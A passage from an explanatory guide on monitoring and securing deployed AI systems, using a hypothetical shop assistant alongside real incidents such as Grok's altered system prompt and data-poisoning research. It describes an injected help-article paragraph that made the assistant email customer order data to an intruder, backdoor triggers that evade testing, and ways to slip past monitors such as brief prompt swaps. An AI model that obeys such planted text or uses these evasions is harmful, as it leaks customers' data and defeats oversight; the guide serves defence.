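The two checks must fail independently. If a holiday sale makes both misfire on the same sessions, and 30% of the first check's false alarms also trip the second, 300 false alerts remain. Signals from different sources are more likely to fail for different reasons. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an AI agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and make the same pattern of network connections. A rule based only on behaviour has to flag both or neither. Adding the address of the remote service separates them, because only the agent contacts a language model.

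The service can also check only some of its sessions. Suppose only 20,000 of its million sessions send data outside the company, and nine of the ten attacks are among them. Running the original detector on just those sessions would give about 20 false alerts and 8.9 true ones. Adding the second check would leave about eight true alerts a day and one false alert every five days. The attack among the other 980,000 sessions would go undetected, so this works best when the excluded sessions can do little harm.

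A small deployer has fewer alerts to deal with. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the shop's 2,000 daily conversations would produce two false alerts a day, which one person could check in a morning. At 7.1%, the rate in Zavrak's better result, they would produce about 142. Even two a day may be too many if months pass without a real attack and the analyst starts closing alerts out of habit. This may have happened with the alert that the shop's analyst misjudged on 25 March.

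### Drift, moving baselines and late labels

Drift is usually a maintenance problem, but it can also be the first sign of an attack. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training chapter on secure AI, describes four stages of drift detection. The operator chooses two periods, summarises the data in each, measures the difference between the summaries, and checks whether chance could explain it.

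If the shop had logged tool calls from the start, it could have compared the first week of March with February by the share of refund conversations in which the assistant sent an email. To check whether a difference was due to chance, the software could have shuffled the conversations between the two periods several thousand times and counted how often the shuffled difference was at least as large as the real one. A sharp rise after 2 March, with no planned change to explain it, would have been a good reason to read some of the emails.

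This method needs no information about which conversations were malicious. It can also reveal changes that an overall score hides. The chapter cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which a dedicated drift detector caught a large shift in the data, caused by COVID-19, that overall accuracy failed to reveal. But a drift alarm does not identify the cause, so staff need the history of changes and separate tests of the model to tell tampering from ordinary drift.

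A slow change is harder to detect, especially if the baseline moves with it. Many operators would want a moving baseline, because a growing business would otherwise set off constant alarms. Suppose the shop compares each day's token use with the average of the previous 30 days, and a thief with a stolen key uses 16,000 more tokens each day than the day before, a rise of 0.016 standard deviations. The average lags 15.5 days behind, so the thief's use never adds more than about 0.25 standard deviations above that average, and after subtracting *k* the cumulative sum tends to fall. Ignoring random variation, the alarm would never sound, even after a year, when the thief would be using 5.8 million tokens a day. With a fixed baseline from before the theft, it would sound on day 56.

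Random variation would eventually trigger the moving-baseline alarm too, after about 142 days, but an alarm that rare is easy to dismiss. A better defence is to also keep a fixed baseline from a period that staff have checked. Business growth will sometimes trigger the fixed-baseline alarm, and staff should then find out whether customers account for the increase before they reset the baseline, because resetting it during an attack makes the attack part of normal behaviour.

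To judge any of these methods, an operator needs labels showing which sessions were attacks. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that, once a system is in use, these labels are often late, expensive or impossible to get. The shop did not know until 8 April that its emails since 2 March were malicious. If it had retrained a classifier on 1 April and labelled every unreported conversation harmless, the classifier would have learned that sending order details to the intruder's address was normal.

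Late labels also make a detector look better than it is, because nobody counts missed attacks until someone discovers them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions would seldom help, since the sample would rarely include an attack. The shop could instead stage harmless attacks, such as a test article that makes the assistant email a dummy order to an address the shop owns, and record how many trigger an alert and how long each alert takes. The results would apply only to attacks like the staged ones, but the shop would have them within days.

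## Detecting unauthorised changes to models, instructions and data

Alerts on emails or token use detect the effects of an attack, but the furniture shop could also look for the change that caused them. The intruder's paragraph was in the returns article from 2 March to 10 April, and comparing the article with an approved copy on any of those days would have revealed it. This check requires an approved copy but no threshold or baseline of normal behaviour. For some parts of an AI system, the operator can't get an approved copy.

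### What someone can change without touching the code

The table lists seven parts of the shop's assistant that affect its answers and are separate from its program code.

| Part | Who can write to it | Record a change leaves | How the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider, or the shop's engineers if they host the model | A new file hash; for a hosted model, at most a new version name | Different answers, perhaps only to rare inputs |
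| System prompt | Staff with editing rights, and anyone who can write to the database that holds it | An edit history, if the shop keeps one | Usually in many conversations at once |
| Retrieved documents | Article editors, and customers if the assistant reads reviews | The editor's version history | Only when the assistant retrieves that document |
| Agent memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads | A memory log, if it names the source | In later conversations, even after the original text has gone |
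| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers, or an outside company that runs the tool | Code history for the shop's own tools, often nothing for others | The model chooses the wrong tool or sends it odd data |
| Safety-filter settings | Administrators | The cloud service's log of administrative actions | Fewer blocked requests |
| Retraining data | Staff who label data, suppliers, and customers who rate answers | Dataset versions, if the shop keeps them | Only after the next retraining |

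Some of these changes are easy to misread or miss. If someone loosens a safety filter, it blocks fewer requests, which could look like an improvement. A tool description is the short text the model uses to determine what a tool does, so an outside company that rewords its tool's description can change the assistant's behaviour without anyone at the shop editing anything.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping versions of prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety policies. If the shop does this, it can compute a hash of each live item every night and compare it with a list of approved hashes. This would take seconds for 300 help articles and a few pages of settings.

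The nightly check would have caught the intruder's edit on 2 March only if approval was separate from editing. The intruder had a contractor's working password, so if saving an article automatically added its new hash to the approved list, the altered article would have passed. The new hash should go on the list only after somebody else, using a different account, has read the edit.

Data that change constantly are harder to check. ReversingLabs' *AI and transparency* warns that digital signatures on such data quickly go out of date. Order records change every minute, so the shop can't keep an approved copy and has to rely on the order system's log of who wrote what.

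### Checking a model file

Model weights stay fixed between releases, so an operator that runs its own copy can check every byte. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers all of a model's files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

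The publisher's software computes a hash of each file and puts the file names and hashes in a list. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the list has not changed since. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

To verify the model, the operator's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on its own disk and compares the two lists. The example below uses invented, shortened hashes.

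| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the file on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 81be | 81be |
| Weights, part 2 | c540 | 2f9d |
| Tokenizer | 07aa | 07aa |
| Configuration | e613 | e613 |

The second part of the weights has changed, so verification fails. If an intruder also changes c540 to 2f9d in the list, the signature no longer matches the list. The intruder could sign the altered list with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid but belong to the wrong person, so the operator has to tell the software whose signature to expect. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the format's reference tool, verification has no sensible default setting for this reason.

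Publishers can sign models with an ordinary key, a certificate or a hardware device. OpenSSF recommends a fourth method, Sigstore, in which the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher therefore has no long-lived key for anyone to steal. Sigstore also records each signing in a public, append-only log, which publishers can monitor to discover whether someone else has signed a model in their name.

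*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same catalogue. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could presumably replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful operator would keep a certificate from an earlier download and compare it with the new one.

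### From the file on disk to the model that answers

Checking a model file at download doesn't detect later changes to it. In OpenSSF's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes two solutions. The operator can move the verified files to storage that nobody can alter, or the software that loads the model can verify the signature each time and stop if verification fails. He says PyTorch and similar toolkits might eventually do this check automatically. For now, an operator can add the verification command to its start-up script.

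One model in NVIDIA's catalogue takes up 131 gigabytes. A server that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need about 66 seconds to check it, which is acceptable at start-up but not before every question.

To prove which version answered a particular customer, the server can also compute one hash of the whole list of files when it loads the model, send it to the log collector and attach it to every request it handles. The hash identifies the files' contents, whereas a model name in a log entry is reliable only if somebody named the files correctly. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes also signing each output together with the model version, training data and configuration behind it. The proposal was an internet draft due to expire on 2 October 2026, not an adopted standard.

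An intruder who controls the server could load an altered model and report the approved hash, so even a signed output is only as trustworthy as the machine that signs it. The furniture shop can't use any of these checks, because it rents its model from a provider and never sees the weights. It has to rely on the version name in the provider's reply.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies who vouched for a set of files but doesn't show that the files are safe. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that a signature ties an author's identity to a claim, so the user can trust that author less if the claim proves false. This deters careless publishers but does little to protect the first user of a bad model.

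Signing a model does not reveal problems that arose before it was signed. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training resumed from the damaged copy and produced a less accurate model. If the company had signed only the final files, they would have passed every signature check. Signing each checkpoint would reveal a change made between saving and resuming, but not one made by the training program itself.

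Inspecting a model's weights also cannot show whether it is malicious. Maruseac says that users find out only by running it. With ordinary software, a reviewer can at least read the source code.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is current. An intruder could replace a model with an older release that has a known weakness, and the old signature would still be valid, so the operator has to check the version as well as the signer.

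OpenSSF is working on a second version of the format that would put further claims in the same file, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. An early proposal gave each signed claim its own line. Maruseac notes that somebody could delete the line containing an unfavourable test result, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. In July 2026 the group was still discussing the design.

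The planned version would also cover datasets and the instruction files that agents read. Maruseac expects the signing tool to need almost no changes to do this, because it treats a model as a folder of files. A signed system prompt would have helped in both of the following cases if the software had rejected unsigned ones.

### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the version that replies on X, directing it to give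 a specific response on a political topic. The modification bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

Users were the first to point out the problem publicly. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies continued for several hours, then stopped, and someone deleted many of them. xAI explained the episode late the next day, after not answering reporters' questions for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change. The company has not said when its own staff noticed the problem.

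The company presumably had some record of the edit, because it could date it to within minutes and knew that it had skipped review. It did not publish that record or the altered text, or name the person responsible. Some users asked Grok, and its replies attributed the edit to a "rogue employee". This is weak evidence, because a chatbot that can search the news may be repeating speculation. Platformer also cautions against relying on Grok's answers about what had changed in its prompt.

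It was the second such discovery in three months. In February, users had found that an edit to the prompt stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed that edit too.

After the May incident, xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspected a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two days later he noted that xAI had blamed different instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people, which did not appear in the published history.

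xAI was updating that history by hand. Willison argued that the company should have the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. His own wrong guess, if xAI's explanation is correct, shows what an incomplete record can do: it offered a plausible cause, and nothing in it indicated that another one was missing.

### McKinsey's internal assistant, 2026

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that on 28 February 2026 the security company's automated testing agent found a database flaw in Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI platform. The flaw let an outsider read and write data without logging in. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. Nobody is known to have changed them, but an attacker could have rewritten the instructions behind the answers that thousands of consultants rely on, without changing any code.

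CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and the firm closed the exposed entry points the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data.

An outsider noticed the flaw after Lilli had been in use for more than two years. By CodeWall's account, McKinsey's own scanners had missed it. It is unclear what record a malicious edit would have left. CodeWall states that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers this too absolute, since a company may log database changes, keep versions of its settings or detect odd behaviour. McKinsey has not said which of these it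 had. Its statement is about access to client data and doesn't mention whether anyone checked the prompts for past changes.

Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files but does not make clear whether its agent retrieved them or only counted what it could have reached. That difference may explain why CodeWall reports such a large exposure while McKinsey reports no sign of access to client data. CodeWall sells automated security testing, so it had a commercial reason to make the finding sound dramatic.

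The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, security director at an Indian sports platform, who regards the flaw as an ordinary application security failure that happened to reach an AI system. He is right about the cause, but editing the assistant's prompt, unlike copying files, can influence every later answer. To rule out such edits, McKinsey would need the text of each prompt on each day the flaw was open.

### Testing a model from the outside

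A deployer that rents its model can't hash the weights, but it can test the model's behaviour. The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a program sends to the model every day. A fall in the score suggests that the model, or another part of the system, has changed.

Because a model's answers vary, the test needs enough probes to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the assistant normally gets 90% of its probes right and a change lowers this to 85%, with each answer varying independently. If the shop runs 100 probes a day and sets its alarm at 16 or more wrong answers, the test would give a false alarm on about 4% of days without the change and catch the change on about 43% of days with it. With 1,000 probes and an alarm at 117 or more wrong answers, the false-alarm rate would be about the same, but the test would catch the change on more than 99% of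 days.

A model's test score can stay the same while its answers change. If a manipulated model recommended one supplier's sofas more often, every answer might still count as correct. To detect such a change, the shop could ask the same open question many times and compare the answers with a stored set from the approved version. A statistical test then estimates how often two sets of answers from the same model would differ this much by chance.

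Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It measures how much the text a commercial service returns differs from the original model's. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across types of alteration was 77.4%. They tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights.

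Those 11 services had not necessarily been attacked, because hosts often compress a model to save money, and compression also changes its answers. A behavioural test can show that the model differs from the reference but not who changed it or why. If the model is closed, the shop has no published weights to compare it with. The shop can only compare new answers with those it stored earlier, so it can't tell whether the model was sound when it collected them.

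Frequent testing also produces false alarms, about 18 a year for a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the shop acted only when a second, independent test on the same day also raised an alarm, it could expect about one false alarm a year. At Gao and colleagues' median detection rate, both tests would detect an alteration on about 60% of days. A lasting change would therefore have a 94% chance of being detected within three days, though a change that someone reversed the same evening could easily go undetected.

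### Why probes miss hidden triggers

An attacker can train a model to behave normally on almost every input but switch to a different behaviour when it encounters a particular word or pattern, called a hidden trigger or backdoor. The model may pass any number of ordinary tests if none of them contains the trigger.

The chance that random probes include the trigger follows the same formula as the chance that a random sample of logs includes an attack. If one in 100,000 prompts contains the trigger, 10,000 probes have only about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and a 95% chance requires about 300,000 probes. Somebody also has to recognise the resulting answer as wrong, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it recommends a slightly worse product.

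By the same formula, if none of 10,000 random probes triggers anything, the tester can be 95% confident only that the trigger appears in fewer than about one in 3,300 prompts. An attacker would choose something much rarer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a specific three-word trigger would match about one in 125 trillion random three-word sequences, so random probing would never find it in practice.

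Planting a trigger in a model takes less access than one might expect. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such examples an attacker needs. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to output gibberish after the phrase.

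One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In this experiment, adding clean data did not weaken the attack. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

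Spot checks would rarely find as few as 250 documents. The largest model was trained on roughly 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

The researchers did not establish that the same number of documents would suffice for much larger models, or for sabotage subtler than making a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. An attacker must also get the documents past any filters the developer uses and into the training set. But the researchers saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. Fine-tuning is closer to the shop's situation if it retrains its assistant on customer conversations, because customers write half of that data.

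Scanning the model itself can work better than probing it at random. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Language models tend to memorise unusual training examples, so the scanner first prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which may include pieces of the poisoned examples. It then tests these fragments as possible triggers, looking for signs such as the model's attention concentrating unusually on the fragment and its answers suddenly becoming less varied.

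The method narrows the search from every possible phrase to a list of suspected triggers. It requires access to the model's weights, so it can't check a model that an operator can use only through an interface. It also works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, so a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways would be harder to find. A clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

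Records of where training data came from help developers respond when an attack is discovered elsewhere. A developer that has stored the address and download date of every web page can check whether a reported set of poisoned pages is in its training data. OpenSSF hopes to link such records to signed models, so that marking one dataset as bad would produce a list of every model trained on it.

### Controlling changes and undoing them

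Tests can miss a bad change, so operators also try to prevent unapproved changes and make all changes easy to reverse. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone could still bypass it and change Grok's prompt. A rule that staff must seek review is weaker than a system in which no employee's account can edit the live prompt.

At the shop, one person could propose a new prompt and a second approve it. Only a deployment program would have permission to put the approved text into the live system. The program would also record the old and new text, both people's names, the reason, the time and a hash in the prompt change log. If the shop published its prompts, the same program could update the public copy, which would avoid the gap Willison found in xAI's public copy.

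A separate checking program could then read the live prompt every five minutes and compare its hash with the latest entry. This would catch an edit made through a flaw like McKinsey's even if the database logged nothing, because the live text would no longer match any approved version. An attacker might evade these checks by swapping the prompt for two minutes and restoring it before the next one. Recording the prompt's hash with every request would expose the swap, provided the software computed the hash from the text the model received.

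Kiledjian recommends treating prompts and settings as some of a company's most valuable assets, and warns against keeping them where a single flaw exposes them along with everything else. The assistant needs to read its prompt but not change it, so its database account should have read-only access. Requiring two people to approve each change won't stop two employees who collude, or a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. It also slows changes, which matters much more during an attack than when updating a greeting.

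The shop can reduce that drawback by requiring two people to approve new text but letting any trained member of staff restore a version that two people have already approved. The colleague who worked out on 8 April what had happened could then have restored the 1 March version of the returns article and stopped the emails that afternoon, two days before the manager did.

A known good version has to include everything that affects behaviour. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends keeping a log of prompt changes and being able to restore a known good version. If the shop restores its February prompt after the provider has replaced the model, nobody may have tested the two together. Platformer describes companies retiring old models without notice, so a deployer can't count on getting the earlier one back. The shop should store its prompt, articles,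 tool descriptions and filter settings as one numbered set, record the model version it tested them on, and run its probes again after restoring them.

Agent memory needs separate treatment because restoring it to an earlier date also erases legitimate notes made since then. If each note is stored with its source, staff can delete only the notes that came from a tampered article. Without sources, they must either lose all the recent notes or keep some that an intruder may have written.

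As with logs, the shop must keep old versions for longer than an intrusion is likely to go unnoticed. If it had saved only the last 30 days of articles, every stored copy of the returns article would have contained the intruder's paragraph by 8 April, and restoring even the oldest copy would have put that paragraph back.

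## Finding and fixing weaknesses after release

Restoring the returns article removes the intruder's paragraph, but the furniture shop's assistant can still email any address, so another intruder could repeat the attack. A security test before launch might have missed this weakness, because it would have covered only the system as it was then and the attacks the testers knew about. Systems change after launch, and new attacks appear.

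### Why a tested system becomes weaker

Suppose the assistant passed a security test in September 2025. The open-source programs it runs on haven't changed since then, but researchers have published flaws in them that anyone can read about. Attackers have also found new wordings that make models follow hidden instructions.

The assistant has gained permissions too. When the testers examined it, it could only read help articles, so a hostile paragraph in one could at worst produce a wrong answer. The shop gave it access to order records in November and an email tool in January. Each addition made sense, but together they let anyone who can edit a help article steal customers' details. Permissions tend to accumulate because adding one solves an immediate problem and removing one might break something. The standard from ETSI, a European standards body, requires organisations to reassess security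 risks when they add or change a setting, and to grant a system only the permissions it needs.

The provider may also replace the model. A new version could answer customers better but obey instructions in a help article that the old version ignored.

### One flaw from report to repair

Langflow is an open-source tool for building chatbots and agents by arranging blocks on a screen. In 2025 its developers fixed a flaw that let strangers run their own code on a Langflow server. An independent researcher, writing on HackerNoon, describes searching the rest of the program for the same mistake and finding it in the part that serves public chatbots. The developers had fixed the first flaw by requiring a login, which would not work for public chatbots because their visitors have no account.

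The table combines the researcher's account with the flaw's public record and the findings of several security companies. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | The researcher reports the flaw privately |
| 10 March | The developers reply and add a fix to their source code |
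| 16 March | The developers publish an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw |
| 17 March, 20:05 UTC | The advisory enters GitHub's database of flaws |
| 18 March, 16:04 UTC | First recorded attack, on a decoy server |
| 18 March, 20:55 UTC | An attacker begins copying keys and passwords from a decoy |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| 26 March | Researchers show that the newest release is still vulnerable |
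| 14 April | Version 1.9.0 comes out with a working fix |

Attackers could have used the flaw from the day it first appeared in a release. The lack of recorded attacks before 18 March is weak evidence that there were none, because Sysdig set up its decoy servers only after the advisory came out (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026).

Nobody had published example attack code by then, so the attackers must have worked from the advisory's description. Publication therefore helped the attackers, but secrecy would have had a drawback too. The developers at first closed the report without publishing it. The researcher persuaded them to publish by pointing out that, without a public identifier, automatic tools would not warn Langflow's users.

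Many users who acted on the warning were still unprotected. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software company JFrog, report in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that they searched the release for the fix and could not find it. They then ran a published attack against both forms in which Langflow is distributed, and it succeeded against both. The developers quickly corrected the advisory, but the only version with a working fix was an unfinished test build. The security company Penligent dates the finished version, 1.9.0, to 14 April.

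Langflow's users were therefore under attack for 27 days without an official release that fixed the flaw. Sysdig estimates that organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. A company that took 20 days to install the 14 April release would have been open to attack until 4 May, 47 days after the first recorded attempt. A company that installed 1.8.2 in March and assumed the problem was fixed could have stayed exposed for much longer.

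### When the clock starts

Reports of very fast attacks often understate the time since disclosure because they count from a later date. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's software and its model providers. In April 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw that let outsiders read its database without logging in. SC Media reports that attackers used the flaw within 36 hours of disclosure. Sysdig counts from 24 April, when the flaw was entered in GitHub's database, but SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* dates the developers' own advisory to 20 April, which means the attackers took five or six days. The 20 hours for Langflow likewise become about two days when counted from 16 March. In both cases, a company that took 20 days to patch would have done so after the attacks began.

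LiteLLM stores the keys to the company's model accounts and the text of prompts and answers, so an intruder who reads its database may get both. A company that installs a gateway for better records has to patch it as urgently as any other software it runs. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 8 May, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Ray, a flaw without a patch

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Anyone who can reach its control page can run code on those machines without logging in. In late 2023, researchers reported this and four other flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the public record, which includes Anyscale's objection that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

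The objection has some force, since Ray is designed to run code. But many users ran Ray outside such a network, and Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* notes that an official set-up guide encouraged them to expose the control page. The dispute also hid the problem, because many scanners skip disputed flaws and Google's flaw database did not list this one.

In March 2024 Oligo found that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, stolen passwords and keys, and used the processors to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo estimates that the attacks had gone on for about seven months, but it partly inferred the start date. The earliest mining program it found dated from 21 February 2024. The internet address that program contacted had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, so the attacks may have begun then.

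A second campaign may have lasted twice as long. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, report that Oligo discovered it in early November 2025 and that it could have been active since September 2024. The attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processing capacity and named their programs after ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's display showed the graphics processors as idle while the attackers' program was using them. A victim who monitored only that display would have seen nothing wrong, though readings taken directly from the processors might have shown the load.

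Ray still had no fixed version in November 2025, so users had to protect it with a firewall or a separate program that requires a login before passing on any traffic.

### How many servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys, and the researchers had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) found hundreds of Langflow servers online that still had known flaws. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Ray count includes every reachable server, not only those with known flaws. Neither figure includes servers that an intruder could reach only from inside a company's network.

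Attackers' interest in Langflow has grown quickly. Reiter and colleagues at VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, list 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had used by mid-August 2026, only one of which was listed before 2026.

AI software still accounts for a small share of exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its own catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, with 28 in AI products and a third in programs for managing website content. The Langflow, LiteLLM and Ray flaws are typical in that an attacker needs no help from a user. Rapid7 found that this was true of 62% of exploited flaws in the second quarter of 2026, up from 53% a year earlier.

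### How long operators have

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups the 495 flaws by the time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that someone had used it.

| First known use | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication, or never formally published | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

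An operator that installed every patch on day 20 would have patched after the first known attack for between 23% and 39% of these flaws. Even patching on the day of publication would have been too late for most of the 23%. However, any particular company is rarely the target of the first attack, so a late patch is still worth installing. The last row is a reason to look for old flaws as well as new ones.

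VulnCheck's median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock project, which reports a much steeper fall, from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. The figures may differ partly because the two sources group flaws differently. If a project groups flaws by year of publication, its recent medians come out too low, because some recently published flaws will only be attacked years from now. VulnCheck avoids this by counting flaws when evidence of an attack appears, however old they are. But a surge in newly published flaws can also lower VulnCheck's figure, because it adds many new flaws that attackers might use.

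### What AI-assisted flaw finding has changed

AI models have made it much easier to look for flaws, and the number of published flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The number that attackers were known to use rose by only 10%. Garrity found 1,061 published flaws that researchers had discovered with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws.

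Early attacks had not become more common either. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within a month of publication, similar to the numbers in 2024 and 2025. The share used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garrity concludes that the danger was real but modest, and that claims about it had been stronger than the evidence supported.

These figures cover only flaws that somebody disclosed and credited to AI, so they probably miss flaws that attackers found with AI and had no reason to announce. They also do not measure how much AI helps attackers turn a published advisory into a working attack. Lumelsky and Elbaz judged that some of the code used against Ray was probably AI-generated, based on its structure and comments. The figures end in June 2026, but evidence of an attack often surfaces months after a flaw becomes public.

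For defenders, the bottleneck is the work that follows discovery. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used the company's model Claude to search for flaws, reported 23,019 findings. By Garrity's count, 126 had led to published flaws, and attackers had used one of them. Someone has to confirm each finding, write a fix and get users to install it, and AI-assisted discovery doesn't by itself speed up any of those steps. A company that checked 100 newly published flaws in late 2025 would have had about 145 to check in the next six months, and without more staff its patches would have arrived later.

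### Knowing what is installed

An operator can only patch software it knows it has. ETSI requires an inventory of an AI system's components and how they depend on each other. The shop's inventory would need to list each program, model, prompt, dataset and tool, along with its version, who is responsible for it and whether outsiders can reach it. For ordinary software, developers can supply a software bill of materials, which lists the smaller packages inside a program. This list is important because the shop might have LiteLLM inside another product without ever having chosen it.

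A matching program can then compare the inventory with public flaw databases every night and alert the person responsible. This is cheap, but it can fail. In March 2026 it would have reported Langflow 1.8.2 as safe because the databases were wrong. It might have missed Ray's flaw because Ray's maker disputed the flaw. It would also miss a Langflow prototype that a developer had set up for a demonstration and forgotten. Sysdig points out that data science teams often install such tools and may not patch them as regularly as a company's main systems.

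The shop can catch some of these cases by scanning its internet addresses from outside its network once a week. For Ray, this is more informative than checking the version number, because the danger depends on whether strangers can reach the control page.

The shop itself has to look for weaknesses in its system prompt and dangerous combinations of its tools, because no flaw database will list them.

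### Testing again when nothing has changed

Because attacks improve, the shop should repeat its security tests on a schedule even if it has changed nothing. If a new weakness is equally likely to arise on any day, testing every 90 days will find it after 45 days on average, provided the test can detect it. Monthly testing reduces the average to 15 days. The tests also need to change, because a system that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

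Past incidents are a good source of tests. The shop could keep the intruder's paragraph from 2 March, write 50 variations of it, put them in a copy of the help articles and test the assistant on that copy with dummy customers. The test should record whether the assistant tries to send an email, because the assistant can leak data while giving a polite and correct answer. As part of the test, the shop should also review the assistant's permissions and remove any it cannot justify.

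Some events, such as a major model update, call for an immediate test. ETSI requires operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again, offer previews, and keep versions separately available. The shop could use a preview to run its 50 attacks on the new model before customers use it. If no preview is available, the shop should test on the day of the change and be ready to switch off the email tool if the results are bad.

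### Hearing from outsiders

Outsiders found the flaws in Langflow and in McKinsey's assistant, so operators need to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. A useful policy includes a contact address, a list of permitted tests, a response time, and a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. The policy is separate from any legal duty to report flaws that attackers are using.

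Some companies also pay for reports of weaknesses through a bug bounty programme. Oligo used OpenAI's programme to hand over OpenAI keys it had found on compromised Ray servers. Payment gives people a reason to look for weaknesses, but it can attract many worthless reports, and AI tools make those easier to produce.

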